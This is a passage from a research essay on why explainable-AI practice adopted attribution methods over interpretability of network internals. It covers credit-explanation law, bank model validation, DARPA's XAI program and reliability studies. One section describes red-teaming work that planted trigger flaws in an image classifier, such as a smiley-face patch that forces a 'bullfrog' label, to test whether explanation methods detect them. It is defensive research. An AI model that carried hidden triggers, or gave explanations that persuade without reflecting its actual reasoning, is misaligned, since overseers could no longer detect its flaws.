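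The main legal duties remain in place, although the CFPB has withdrawn some of its advice about them. On May 12, 2025, it withdrew both the 2023 circular and an earlier one about complex algorithms, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* (CFPB). Those circulars interpreted the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from July 21. The three changes that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (Cooley) concern indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs, not the reasons for refusing credit.

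### What European law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers automated decisions in general. Four of its articles matter here:

- **Articles 13 and 14** require a company that collects personal data, or obtains it from someone else, to tell people about certain automated decisions. It must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.
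- **Article 15** lets people request the same information later.
- **Article 22** gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person explicitly consents. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

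None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, does, but recitals are not binding. Legal scholars disagreed about whether the right existed, so between 2016 and 2021 a company could not be sure whether or how it had to explain individual decisions.

Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) later clarified the law. In 2023, the court decided that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the score counts as one when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

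The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), concerned a mobile phone company that refused a woman a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

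An expert appointed by an Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the data and mathematical formula it had used to score a woman, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check this information.

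The CJEU recognised a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved" in the decision, and Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied. The Court ruled out both a complex formula and a detailed description of every step as not concise and intelligible enough, even though the right sounds like a demand for the model's internal steps. It suggested that telling the woman how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

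Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

The ruling favours explanations in terms of input features, but not necessarily attribution. The two lenders' models in the earlier example gave an applicant identical Shapley values, but replacing the applicant's debt with other applicants' debts would lower the score by an average of 30 points in the first model and 20 in the second. A counterfactual explanation, such as the one in the Medicare case, answers the Court's question about different data more directly.

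A list of units and weights would probably fail for the same reason as a formula. A concept-based explanation might do better, such as "The model treated your pattern of deposits as a sign of self-employment." This is concise and, if true, may describe the principles behind the decision better than a list of columns would. So European law does not rule out representation-level explanations, but companies can comply without them.

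Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a more explicit right to an explanation. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decision significantly affects a person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR may cover many of the same cases.

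The AI Act came too late to explain companies' choices between 2016 and 2021. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 without the right to an explanation now in Article 86, and it became law in 2024. Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest.

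### Banks had to justify whole models

Regulators wanted more than reasons for individual decisions. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011), usually known as SR 11-7, two US bank regulators told banks to validate every component of a model, including the processing that turns inputs into estimates, whether the bank built the model or got it from a vendor.

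Validation mainly required banks to evaluate a model's conceptual soundness, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. Conceptual soundness meant the quality of the model's design and construction, including its theory, assumptions, data, choice of variables and calculations.

This demand existed five years before the XAI boom, and it is hard to apply to a neural network. Developers can justify the training data and the number of layers, but they do not choose what each unit detects. Concept vectors or circuits would have been a natural way to find out what the network had learned.

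Banks did not need these methods, however, because the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended other tests. These included:

- **Documentation:** developers record the theory, data and assumptions behind the model and compare it with alternatives.
- **Sensitivity analysis:** validators change the inputs and see whether the output changes by a reasonable amount.
- **Benchmarking:** they compare the model's estimates with those of another model or data source.
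- **Back-testing:** they compare its forecasts with real outcomes from a period that developers did not use to build it.

Suppose a model predicts a 4% chance of default for someone with an income of $40,000. At $39,000 it predicts 4.1%, but at $38,900 it predicts 9%. The sudden jump suggests that the model is unstable, and the validator can discover this without knowing how the model works inside. The bank can then modify the model, restrict its use or replace it.

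Evidence of how banks applied this to machine learning is limited. People at financial organisations told Bhatt and colleagues that every model had to pass an internal audit before deployment, with risk and legal teams reviewing it. They saw explanation tools as a way to check a model's soundness on various data points, and they wanted to run sensitivity analyses. Organization A's risk analysts already reviewed Shapley values before a model's launch. So banks meant to assess the whole model through many local tests.

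These tests can miss problems that appear only when several inputs have unusual values together. SR 11-7 advised banks to vary several inputs at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 60 features has 1,770 pairs of features and 34,220 sets of three, and each feature can take many values. Back-testing also misses these problems if the combination of values did not occur in the past.

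In their 2021 Federal Register notice, US regulators warned that without insight into a system's "general operating principles", managers might be unable to judge how it would behave in unforeseen circumstances. They asked banks how they used "post-hoc" methods, which explain a finished model's outputs, to evaluate conceptual soundness. They also asked how common these methods were and what limitations they had. But the regulators defined explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", and they did not ask banks to examine what a model had learned to represent.

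SR 11-7 therefore weakens the argument from demand but doesn't overturn it. Some companies needed assurance about a whole model, not only reasons for its individual decisions. But they could pass validation without understanding the model's internal representations, so the guidance gave them little reason to pay for TCAV or circuit analysis.

The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026) still includes conceptual soundness, but accepts that for some models, using "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

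On the same day, in *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. It announced that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the generative models and agents that the new guidance leaves out. For the models the guidance covers, a bank can still choose benchmarking without ever examining their internal workings.

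## What did DARPA and researchers count as a good explanation?

Companies could adopt only the methods that researchers had developed, so researchers' goals may also have favored attribution. DARPA's XAI program, which ran from May 2017 to 2021, put its goals in writing. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) defined the program's target as an end user who depends on an AI system's recommendations, decisions or actions. An intelligence analyst, for example, needs to know why a system flagged certain activity for investigation. The operator of an autonomous vehicle needs to understand how it makes decisions before sending it on another mission.

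This focus on users came partly from experience with older AI systems, which followed logical rules and could list the steps of their reasoning. Users still found these systems hard to understand, and Gunning and Aha concluded that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. DARPA's teams could study those workings, but they had to turn their findings into something an analyst or operator could use.

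The program had three strategies:

- **Deep explanation** changes neural networks so that they learn more explainable features or generate explanations.
- **Interpretable models** replace neural networks with more structured models, such as lists of rules or models of cause and effect.
- **Model induction** treats any model as a black box and infers a simpler model from its behaviour. Gunning and Aha gave LIME as an example.

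Deep explanation included methods for interpreting a network's internal representations, since Gunning and Aha mentioned existing techniques for matching concepts to a network's units. But they also suggested training a second network to generate explanations, much as networks generate captions for photographs, without identifying the features the first network used. Such an explanation could be fluent and persuasive without reflecting how the first network reached its answer.

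Eleven teams developed explainable systems. Five worked on analysing data such as images and video, three on autonomous systems and three on both. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results.

### Concepts from inside the network

At least three of the eleven teams planned to use what a network had learned to represent.

| Team | What it planned to take from the network | What the user would get |
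|---|---|---|
| Raytheon BBN, with MIT and others | Individual neurons matched to concepts | Sentences, heatmaps, similar cases and rejected alternatives |
| Charles River Analytics | The network's representation of concepts that users define | A narrative about how the concepts influenced the output |
| Oregon State University | A small set of features that a second network learns from the first | Experts' descriptions of the features, and saliency maps |

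Raytheon BBN's team included Bau, who had led the work on network dissection. The team studied visual question answering, in which a system answers plain-English questions about a picture. If the neurons for wheels and handlebars were active, the system might explain, "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars".

The labels from network dissection are not enough to support this sentence, which gives a reason for one answer. The word "because" is justified only if the wheel and handlebar neurons affected that answer.

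Researchers were slower to turn what neurons represent into sentences than to generate explanations by other means. In *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering* (2018), Wu and Mooney of the Raytheon BBN team generated explanations whose words were linked to the image regions that the system had attended to. They left the use of concepts from network dissection to future work. Their later system retrieved human-written explanations for each possible answer and used them to help write a new explanation. Crowd workers rated 55.6% of its explanations as good as or better than human ones, compared with 49.5% for the earlier system. These ratings show progress in writing convincing explanations, but crowd workers can't tell from a sentence whether it describes what happened inside the network.

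Charles River Analytics moved further from the network's internals. It originally planned to find out how a network represented user-defined concepts, then add or remove those concepts in experiments and build a causal model of their effects. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes an early version that learned its causal graph with an autoencoder, without needing labelled concepts.

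By the end of the program, the team was explaining agents that had learned to play video games by trial and error. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe a separate causal model whose outputs were the agent's actions. Its inputs were facts about the game, such as the number of enemies, chosen because users could understand them. If a vision system misses a pedestrian, a useful explanation might be that it would have detected the pedestrian in brighter clothing, which doesn't correspond to a change in any single pixel.

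The explanations therefore still used concepts, but the team took them from the game instead of looking for them in the network. Druce and colleagues suggested that future work could add the activations of intermediate layers to make the causal model more accurate. Explaining the system to users had favoured concepts over pixels, as Kim and colleagues had hoped when they designed TCAV, but it had not required anyone to establish how the network represented those concepts.

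### An explanation or a reason?

The Charles River team also found that some behaviour did not have the kind of explanation the team wanted. It had trained an agent to play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played well and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The team hoped to explain these moves by saying, for instance, that the agent had turned west to avoid an enemy and would otherwise have gone straight on.

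The explanations made no sense, and the team first assumed its software was faulty. The team then tested the agent with fewer enemies, with parts of the board covered and with the player in a different position. The agent's score collapsed each time, although the new situations were no harder. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning a general rule.

Druce and colleagues called the agent's actions "fundamentally unexplainable" and compared the agent to an actor who leaves the stage because the script says so. A researcher could still, in principle, trace how the agent's network recognised the situation and produced the memorised move. But for this team, a good explanation meant the kind of reason an operator would accept from a colleague, and the agent had none.

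Even an accurate causal model gave Druce and colleagues too many reasons to choose from. Suppose an agent fails whenever an enemy is in the bottom left of the map and the player has an odd number of soldiers. It is correct to say that the agent would have succeeded if the enemy had been elsewhere, and also that it would have succeeded if the player had had one soldier fewer. Druce and colleagues give the example of flowers that died because nobody watered them. The Queen of England could have saved them, but people blame the gardener. The team found no general way to automate this judgement.

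### How DARPA measured success

Gunning and Aha wrote that it would be convenient to measure a model's explainability automatically. They nevertheless insisted on experiments with people, using four main measures:

| Measure | What the evaluators wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Do users find the explanation clear and useful? |
| Mental model | Do users understand individual decisions and the overall model? Can they judge its strengths and weaknesses and predict what it will do? |
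| Task performance | Do users make better decisions with the explanation? |
| Appropriate trust | Do users know when to rely on the system and when not to? |

A team could earn extra credit if its users were able to identify and correct the system's errors.

These aims allowed for global explanation, since the mental-model measure included understanding "the overall model". But none of the four measures directly tested whether an explanation matched the network's internal steps, so a false explanation could do well if it helped people predict the system. Explanations that were too long to absorb could fail even if they were true.

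In a typical experiment, some participants used a system with explanations and others used it without them. The Charles River team's participants had no background in AI and would use the explanations for about an hour. The team first tried a complex version of the strategy game StarCraft 2, but had to simplify it because an hour was too short to cover the agent's many behaviours. In that time, researchers could have conveyed the results of thousands of hours of circuit analysis only as a short summary.

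### What the experiments found

The Oregon State team tested explanations of an agent that controlled a tank and chose which part of a map to attack. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues report that 124 people watched the agent make 14 decisions. One group saw no explanations. The others saw saliency maps, bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each action, or both. Participants predicted each decision before seeing it and, at the end, described in writing how they thought the agent worked.

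Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group that saw none. Predictions were erratic in every group and showed no evidence of improving with practice. So a saliency map alone did not reliably help people understand the agent, even by DARPA's user-centred standard.

The team suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of the game. The team built a new agent that predicted the consequences of its actions and chose among them by searching a tree of possible futures. The full tree completely explained each choice but was too big to show, so users could explore only part of it.

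In a study of 22 people, those who could see the predicted futures made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 in the other group. The team then gave people a procedure for using the explanations, adapted from the US Army's reviews after missions. People who used the procedure found the agent's flaws more accurately than people who had the same explanations without it. The lesson was that most people can use even a true account of a mechanism only if someone selects what to show them and guides them through it.

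In Charles River's final study, people defended a base in StarCraft 2 and could hand half of their soldiers to an AI. The team had planted faults in the AI, including one involving an odd number of soldiers. After seeing the explanations, participants understood the AI better and scored higher, and the team found no significant improvement without explanations. Some participants moved their own soldiers to keep the AI out of situations where it would fail. But some rejected correct explanations because a human would never fail that way.

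Raytheon BBN's team ran one of the program's few tests of a global explanation. Ferguson, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium*, wrote a short set of rules about their visual question answering system:

1. It is almost always right if the answer is a sport, an animal or a location.
2. It is almost always wrong if it has to read letters or numbers.
3. If the question is "how many", it is usually right when the answer is two, sometimes when it is one, and usually wrong otherwise.
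4. In all other cases, it is right slightly more often than it is wrong.

Crowd workers then looked at pictures and questions and predicted whether the system would answer correctly. They were right 61.4% of the time without the rules and 63.9% with them, a statistically significant gain of about one correct prediction in every 40. The team derived the rules from the system's answers without looking inside the network, so the rules describe where the system fails but don't explain why. The result therefore provides little evidence about representation-level explanation.

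*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA briefing by Turek from July 2021, summarizes the program's studies, which involved about 12,700 people. Of these, 10,800 took part without supervision, for example online. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

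These findings supported short explanations, but not attribution in particular. In another Raytheon BBN experiment, people learning to tell similar bird species apart reached 71.1% accuracy without explanations, 74.3% with heatmaps and 78.8% with counterfactual images. The counterfactual images showed what part of a picture would have to change for the system to name a different species. Radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain a diagnostic system became better at predicting the system's output than at predicting the disease.

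DARPA's funding alone also cannot have caused companies to adopt attribution, because LIME was available more than a year before the program's research began and SHAP came out in the month it started. The program is better evidence of what many researchers valued than of why a bank or technology company chose a particular tool.

### From revealing a mechanism to helping a user

Ferguson and colleagues describe how priorities changed during the program. The teams first tried to reveal how a system made decisions, which meant translating its internal representations and mechanisms into a compact form people could understand. Many then turned to helping users make better choices. In the final year, some teams, including theirs, explored explanations that a user could edit to change what the system did.

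The last of these aims led back to the network's internals. Bau and others on the team developed a way to edit the rules of a network that generates images. Their method treats a layer's weights, W, as a memory that converts one pattern of activations, k, into another, v, so that Wk = v. If a user wants k to produce a new pattern, v*, the smallest change to the weights that achieves this is, in the simplest case,

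W′ = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives v*, as required. Any pattern at right angles to k still produces the same output as before, because its product with kᵀ is zero. The full method is also designed to minimise changes to the output of other patterns. In one demonstration, a user selected a tree and the tops of a few towers, and the network then generated towers with trees on top.

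The edits also revealed that a model of human faces had separate rules for children and adults, so a user could change the children's faces without affecting the adults'. This research studied the network's internal representations, and people could use its interface without knowing anything about the weights. But it helped them alter pictures, whereas DARPA's analyst needed to decide whether to believe an answer.

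Users were less successful at judging a classifier's features. In one experiment, crowd workers chose which of five features should count against a new type of aircraft. They chose correctly 38% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but their mistakes were so harmful that the classifier barely improved on average. Ferguson and colleagues noted that people with some knowledge of the system seemed to do better, which is a problem for a program aimed at users without that knowledge.

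### A different standard of success

While DARPA's teams tested explanations on users, the circuits researchers asked whether anyone could reverse engineer a neural network, as a programmer might reconstruct source code. "This generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do," Olah told his audience in 2020. He added that machine learning had no tradition of evaluating claims about what neurons detect.

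Olah and colleagues described two standards that the field had borrowed from neighbouring disciplines. Researchers with a background in deep learning wanted benchmarks to score each method, while those who studied how people use computers preferred experiments with users. The circuits team's own test was whether someone who understood a circuit could predict what would happen when its weights changed.

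An explanation could meet one standard and fail another. The account of curve detectors in InceptionV1 made predictions the team could check, but it would not have helped an analyst decide whether to trust a classification. Raytheon BBN's four rules helped people a little but did not explain anything about the network.

Some researchers openly accepted this trade-off. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) called communication the key challenge and noted that an explanatory model can be applied to any AI system but "inherently differs from the way the AI system actually operates".

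Olah and colleagues, who studied circuits, acknowledged a worry among interpretability researchers that their findings seemed too qualitative to be regarded as scientific. They replied that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result, and that scientists had neglected the microscope for about fifty years before that discovery. In 2024, Anthropic argued that familiar summary statistics are easy to defend but can mislead a young field that does not yet know what to measure. The warning is fair, but it does not give toolmakers or customers a way to tell a good circuit analysis from a bad one.

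### Publishing outside the usual conferences

The original circuits articles appeared between March 2020 and April 2021 in Distill, an online journal known for interactive diagrams. The editors wrote in Distill (2018) that the journal mainly served to legitimize research in unconventional formats, and they were content for it to stay small. Many contributors knew one another, so the editors often had to bring in independent colleagues to avoid conflicts of interest.

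The journal Distill (2021) announced a hiatus on July 2, 2021, after five years. Its editors had come to doubt that running a journal made more sense than encouraging authors to self-publish. The circuits researchers did so in December 2021, when Anthropic published a mathematical framework for circuits in language models on its own website.

The work was published outside the main conferences, so people who followed those conferences could more easily miss it. But that cannot explain why representation-level methods in general saw limited use, because network dissection and TCAV both appeared at major conferences.

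### Two communities and their complaints

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the circuits researchers became a separate community. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which dominated research on explaining image networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the circuits approach was new and important in that field.

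Researchers who studied language were more willing to examine networks' internals. From 2016, they trained classifiers called probes to read grammatical and other properties from a network's activations, much as TCAV does with visual concepts. They also studied individual neurons and sometimes altered them to test their effects. Their first workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, took place in 2018, and the leading conference on language processing gave the subject its own track in 2020.

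The circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, and many newcomers joined them, often because they believed advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023, this community shared most of its work on blogs, internet forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed publishing at all because they feared a better understanding of models would speed up dangerous progress. Many established language researchers did not know this community existed.

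When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, established researchers complained that these papers ignored earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their account of language models in 2021 or 2022.

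Saphra and Wiegreffe had both worked in the older language community, and much of their evidence for the dispute comes from social media posts. The posts show that people were annoyed, but not how often newcomers overlooked relevant work. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular and bringing money into it.

The opposite complaint, that XAI neglected mechanisms, has continued since the early dispute over saliency maps ended. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that the field confuses correlation with causation and gives LIME as an example. This is only partly fair, because LIME does test cause and effect by altering a model's inputs, although its linear model can misrepresent the effects and doesn't show the steps between input and output.

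Mechanistic research does not always meet a strict causal standard either. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many researchers now use "mechanistic" for any study of a model's internals, including studies that only find correlations. Some mechanistic researchers have even adopted gradient-based attribution, the kind of method Olah had wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from.

Research on internals had gained standing in language processing by 2020, but the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed at about that time still reported no use of global techniques. This also limits how much academic neglect can explain why explanations of internals stayed marginal in explainable AI.

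## Were these methods passed over because they were unreliable?

A company takes a risk when it gives a regulator explanations it can't defend. Suppose a bank reports that one unit in its fraud model detects stolen cards, but its only evidence is a list of transactions that activate the unit. A bank might reasonably avoid such a method until someone finds a way to check the explanations it produces.

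There were reasons to be cautious about these methods. TCAV's significance test could pass irrelevant concepts, and network dissection could label a unit with a concept even when the unit's activations overlapped only slightly with it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued more broadly that researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

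Pictures of what excites a neuron can be misleading. If a neuron responds to random static, a search for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate it most. A neuron with an obvious meaning may also contribute little to the network's performance. Researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, but removing it barely affected the model's ability to detect sentiment.

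Leavitt and Morcos also gave examples of testable claims. If single neurons that respond to curves matter, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing the most selective ones should reduce it most. If the network represents curves across many neurons, removing the direction that encodes curves should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

Their other main example of misleading research was saliency maps, an attribution method, and they presented concept activation vectors as a response to the difficulty of quantifying what such maps show. So unreliability can explain companies' choices only if attribution had proved more reliable, or if companies believed it had.

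### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a saliency map changes when a network loses what it has learned. If the map stays the same, it can't be explaining anything the network learned. Kim, who had led the work on TCAV, co-wrote the paper.

In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. For Inception V3, this took 17 steps. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. The results of randomising the weights varied by method:

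| Method | How it scores the image | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the class score to each pixel | The map changes |
| GradCAM | Gradients and activations at the last convolutional layer | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients, with negative values removed at each layer | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost none |
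| Gradient × input | Each pixel's gradient times its value | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up from a baseline to the real image | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |

The outline survives in the last two methods because they multiply by the image itself. Suppose a picture of a handwritten digit has a white stroke, a faint grey edge and a black background:

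| Pixel | Value | Trained gradient | Trained product | Random gradient | Random product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 1 | 2 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Edge | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Background | 0 | −4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Without signs, the stroke ranks first, the edge second and the background last in both networks' heatmaps, so the rank correlation between them is 1. With signs, it falls to −0.5. Someone looking at the unsigned heatmaps would see the digit both times and might conclude that both networks had recognised it.

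Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. This helps explain why the maps look convincing. People expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird, and a map that highlights edges will highlight the bird's outline.

The checks did not discredit attribution as a whole. They did not cover LIME or SHAP, and plain gradients passed. *Investigating sanity checks...* (2021) reran the checks and found that DeepLift SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, did respond to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that the outcome depends on the images used, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified test. Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example,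 applies it to the maps of a new image classifier.

### When two explanations disagree

Companies using attribution on tabular data faced a different problem, which was that the methods could disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree.

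The interviewees cared most about the top features, so Krishna and colleagues measured agreement between two explanations, A and B, as

|top k features of A ∩ top k features of B| / k.

If A lists income, debt and age, and B lists debt, income and savings, they share two of three features, so their agreement is 0.67. A stricter measure that counts only features in the same position gives 0.

The study compared six attribution methods on tables, text and images. For news articles, the stricter measure of agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, LIME and SHAP ranked regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was only 0.001.

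Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model's score is 4a + b, and an applicant has a = 1 and b = 10. The gradient ranks a first, because raising a by one adds four points and raising b by one adds only one. Gradient × input ranks b first, because b contributes 10 points and a contributes 4. Both rankings are correct, but a lender that wants to name the main reason for a score must know whether it means the input that would change the score most per unit or the one that contributed the most points.

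Many practitioners had no good way to resolve disagreements between explanations. In a separate study of 25 people from universities and companies, 14 said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, and another five had no clear way to resolve the conflict. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

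### Data scientists misread the charts

An accurate attribution can still mislead someone who misunderstands it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, and others used Microsoft's InterpretML.

The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. This created a suspicious jump in the predictions at that age, but only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

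Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but said, "I figure they were showing SHAP values for a reason."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels that made the least important features look the most important. This group was less confident in the model, but not significantly less confident that the explanations were reasonable, nor significantly less willing to deploy the model. Across both tools, only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of one prediction meant. About 55% did not understand them at all.

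SHAP users read their charts less accurately than InterpretML users did. Nori and Jenkins had a stake in this comparison because they had helped create InterpretML, although the team had registered its main analyses in advance. The participants' mistakes show that a company could compute SHAP values correctly and still approve a faulty model, not that the values were wrong.

### Can an explanation reveal a hidden flaw?

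Separate tests can't show whether attribution was more reliable than representation-level methods, because each test measures something different. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested both kinds of method on the same task. The researchers trained image networks to rely on an irrelevant signal and checked whether the explanations revealed it.

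The images were x-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a network was flawed, the researchers added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as flawed if more than 85% of these images moved into the class associated with the signal, and as sound if fewer than 10% did so for every signal and class.

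Attribution methods could find the tag when the image contained it, but they also raised false alarms. On the hand x-rays, maps of a flawed network scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map highlighting only the tag, where 1 means identical. Maps of a sound network, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. Guided backpropagation scored highest for both networks, so the method that was best at finding the tag also raised more false alarms.

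TCAV detected the tag and stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. If they tested only other concepts, the flawed and sound networks looked alike. TCAV was less prone to false alarms. Influence functions, which point to training examples, also required the user to know what to look for.

The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some received a warning about possible irrelevant signals. The table gives the median ratings:

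| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the flawed model. Their median rating of it was one point lower than that of people given SmoothGrad or influence functions, and two points lower than that of people given no explanation. This advantage for TCAV is small. TCAV users also rated the sound model lower after a warning, so the gap between sound and flawed models was one point for both TCAV and SmoothGrad.

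TCAV was not reliable enough to find an unknown flaw. If a hospital already suspects that its model relies on a tag, it can check without an explanation method by adding the tag to some x-rays and seeing whether the predictions change, as the researchers did. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more favourable to explanations, arguing that some may help detect unknown signals.

### Forks, frogs and planted flaws

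In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 flaws in an image classifier. For example, a smiley-face patch made it classify pictures as bullfrogs, and a fork made it more likely to classify them as cicadas. Other flaws depended on the style of the whole picture, such as a jellybean-like texture.

One study gave 16 attribution methods from Captum an advantage by applying them to images that already contained a trigger patch. It measured the correlation between each method's attribution map and the patch's location. Only occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records how the score changes, consistently beat an edge detector. Five others, including LIME and one method based on Shapley values, beat it modestly on average.

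Nine other methods had to create images that revealed the triggers, without access to any examples. The researchers showed these images to people and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked well for flaws based on style.

Two of the nine methods used feature visualization on neurons inside the network, much as the circuits researchers had. For each flaw, Casper and colleagues chose ten neurons that strongly raised the score of the wrong class. Images synthesised for these neurons helped people less than images synthesised for the class's output unit. They suggested that the network recognised triggers through patterns across several neurons, and that many of the images showed irrelevant features.

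The most successful methods came mainly from research on fooling classifiers. They searched for image features that caused a particular error, without trying to explain what each internal unit represented. The experiment doesn't show how far apart attribution and these methods were overall, because one half measured correlations with a patch and the other measured people's answers. But neither saliency maps nor pictures of inner neurons reliably revealed the flaws.

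### Would companies have known?

One defence of the unreliability explanation is that attribution's failures became known only after companies had adopted it. This is partly true for SHAP, which several toolkits included by the time Kaur and colleagues (2020) and Krishna and colleagues (2022) published their studies.

Unreliability is a less convincing explanation given that saliency maps stayed in use after studies had found problems with them. Adebayo's team published its sanity checks for saliency maps in October 2018, a year before Google Cloud launched its explanation service with integrated gradients. Kim and colleagues had reported even earlier that people reading saliency maps did little better than chance. Captum still offered guided backpropagation when Casper's team ran its tests, years after that method had failed the sanity checks.

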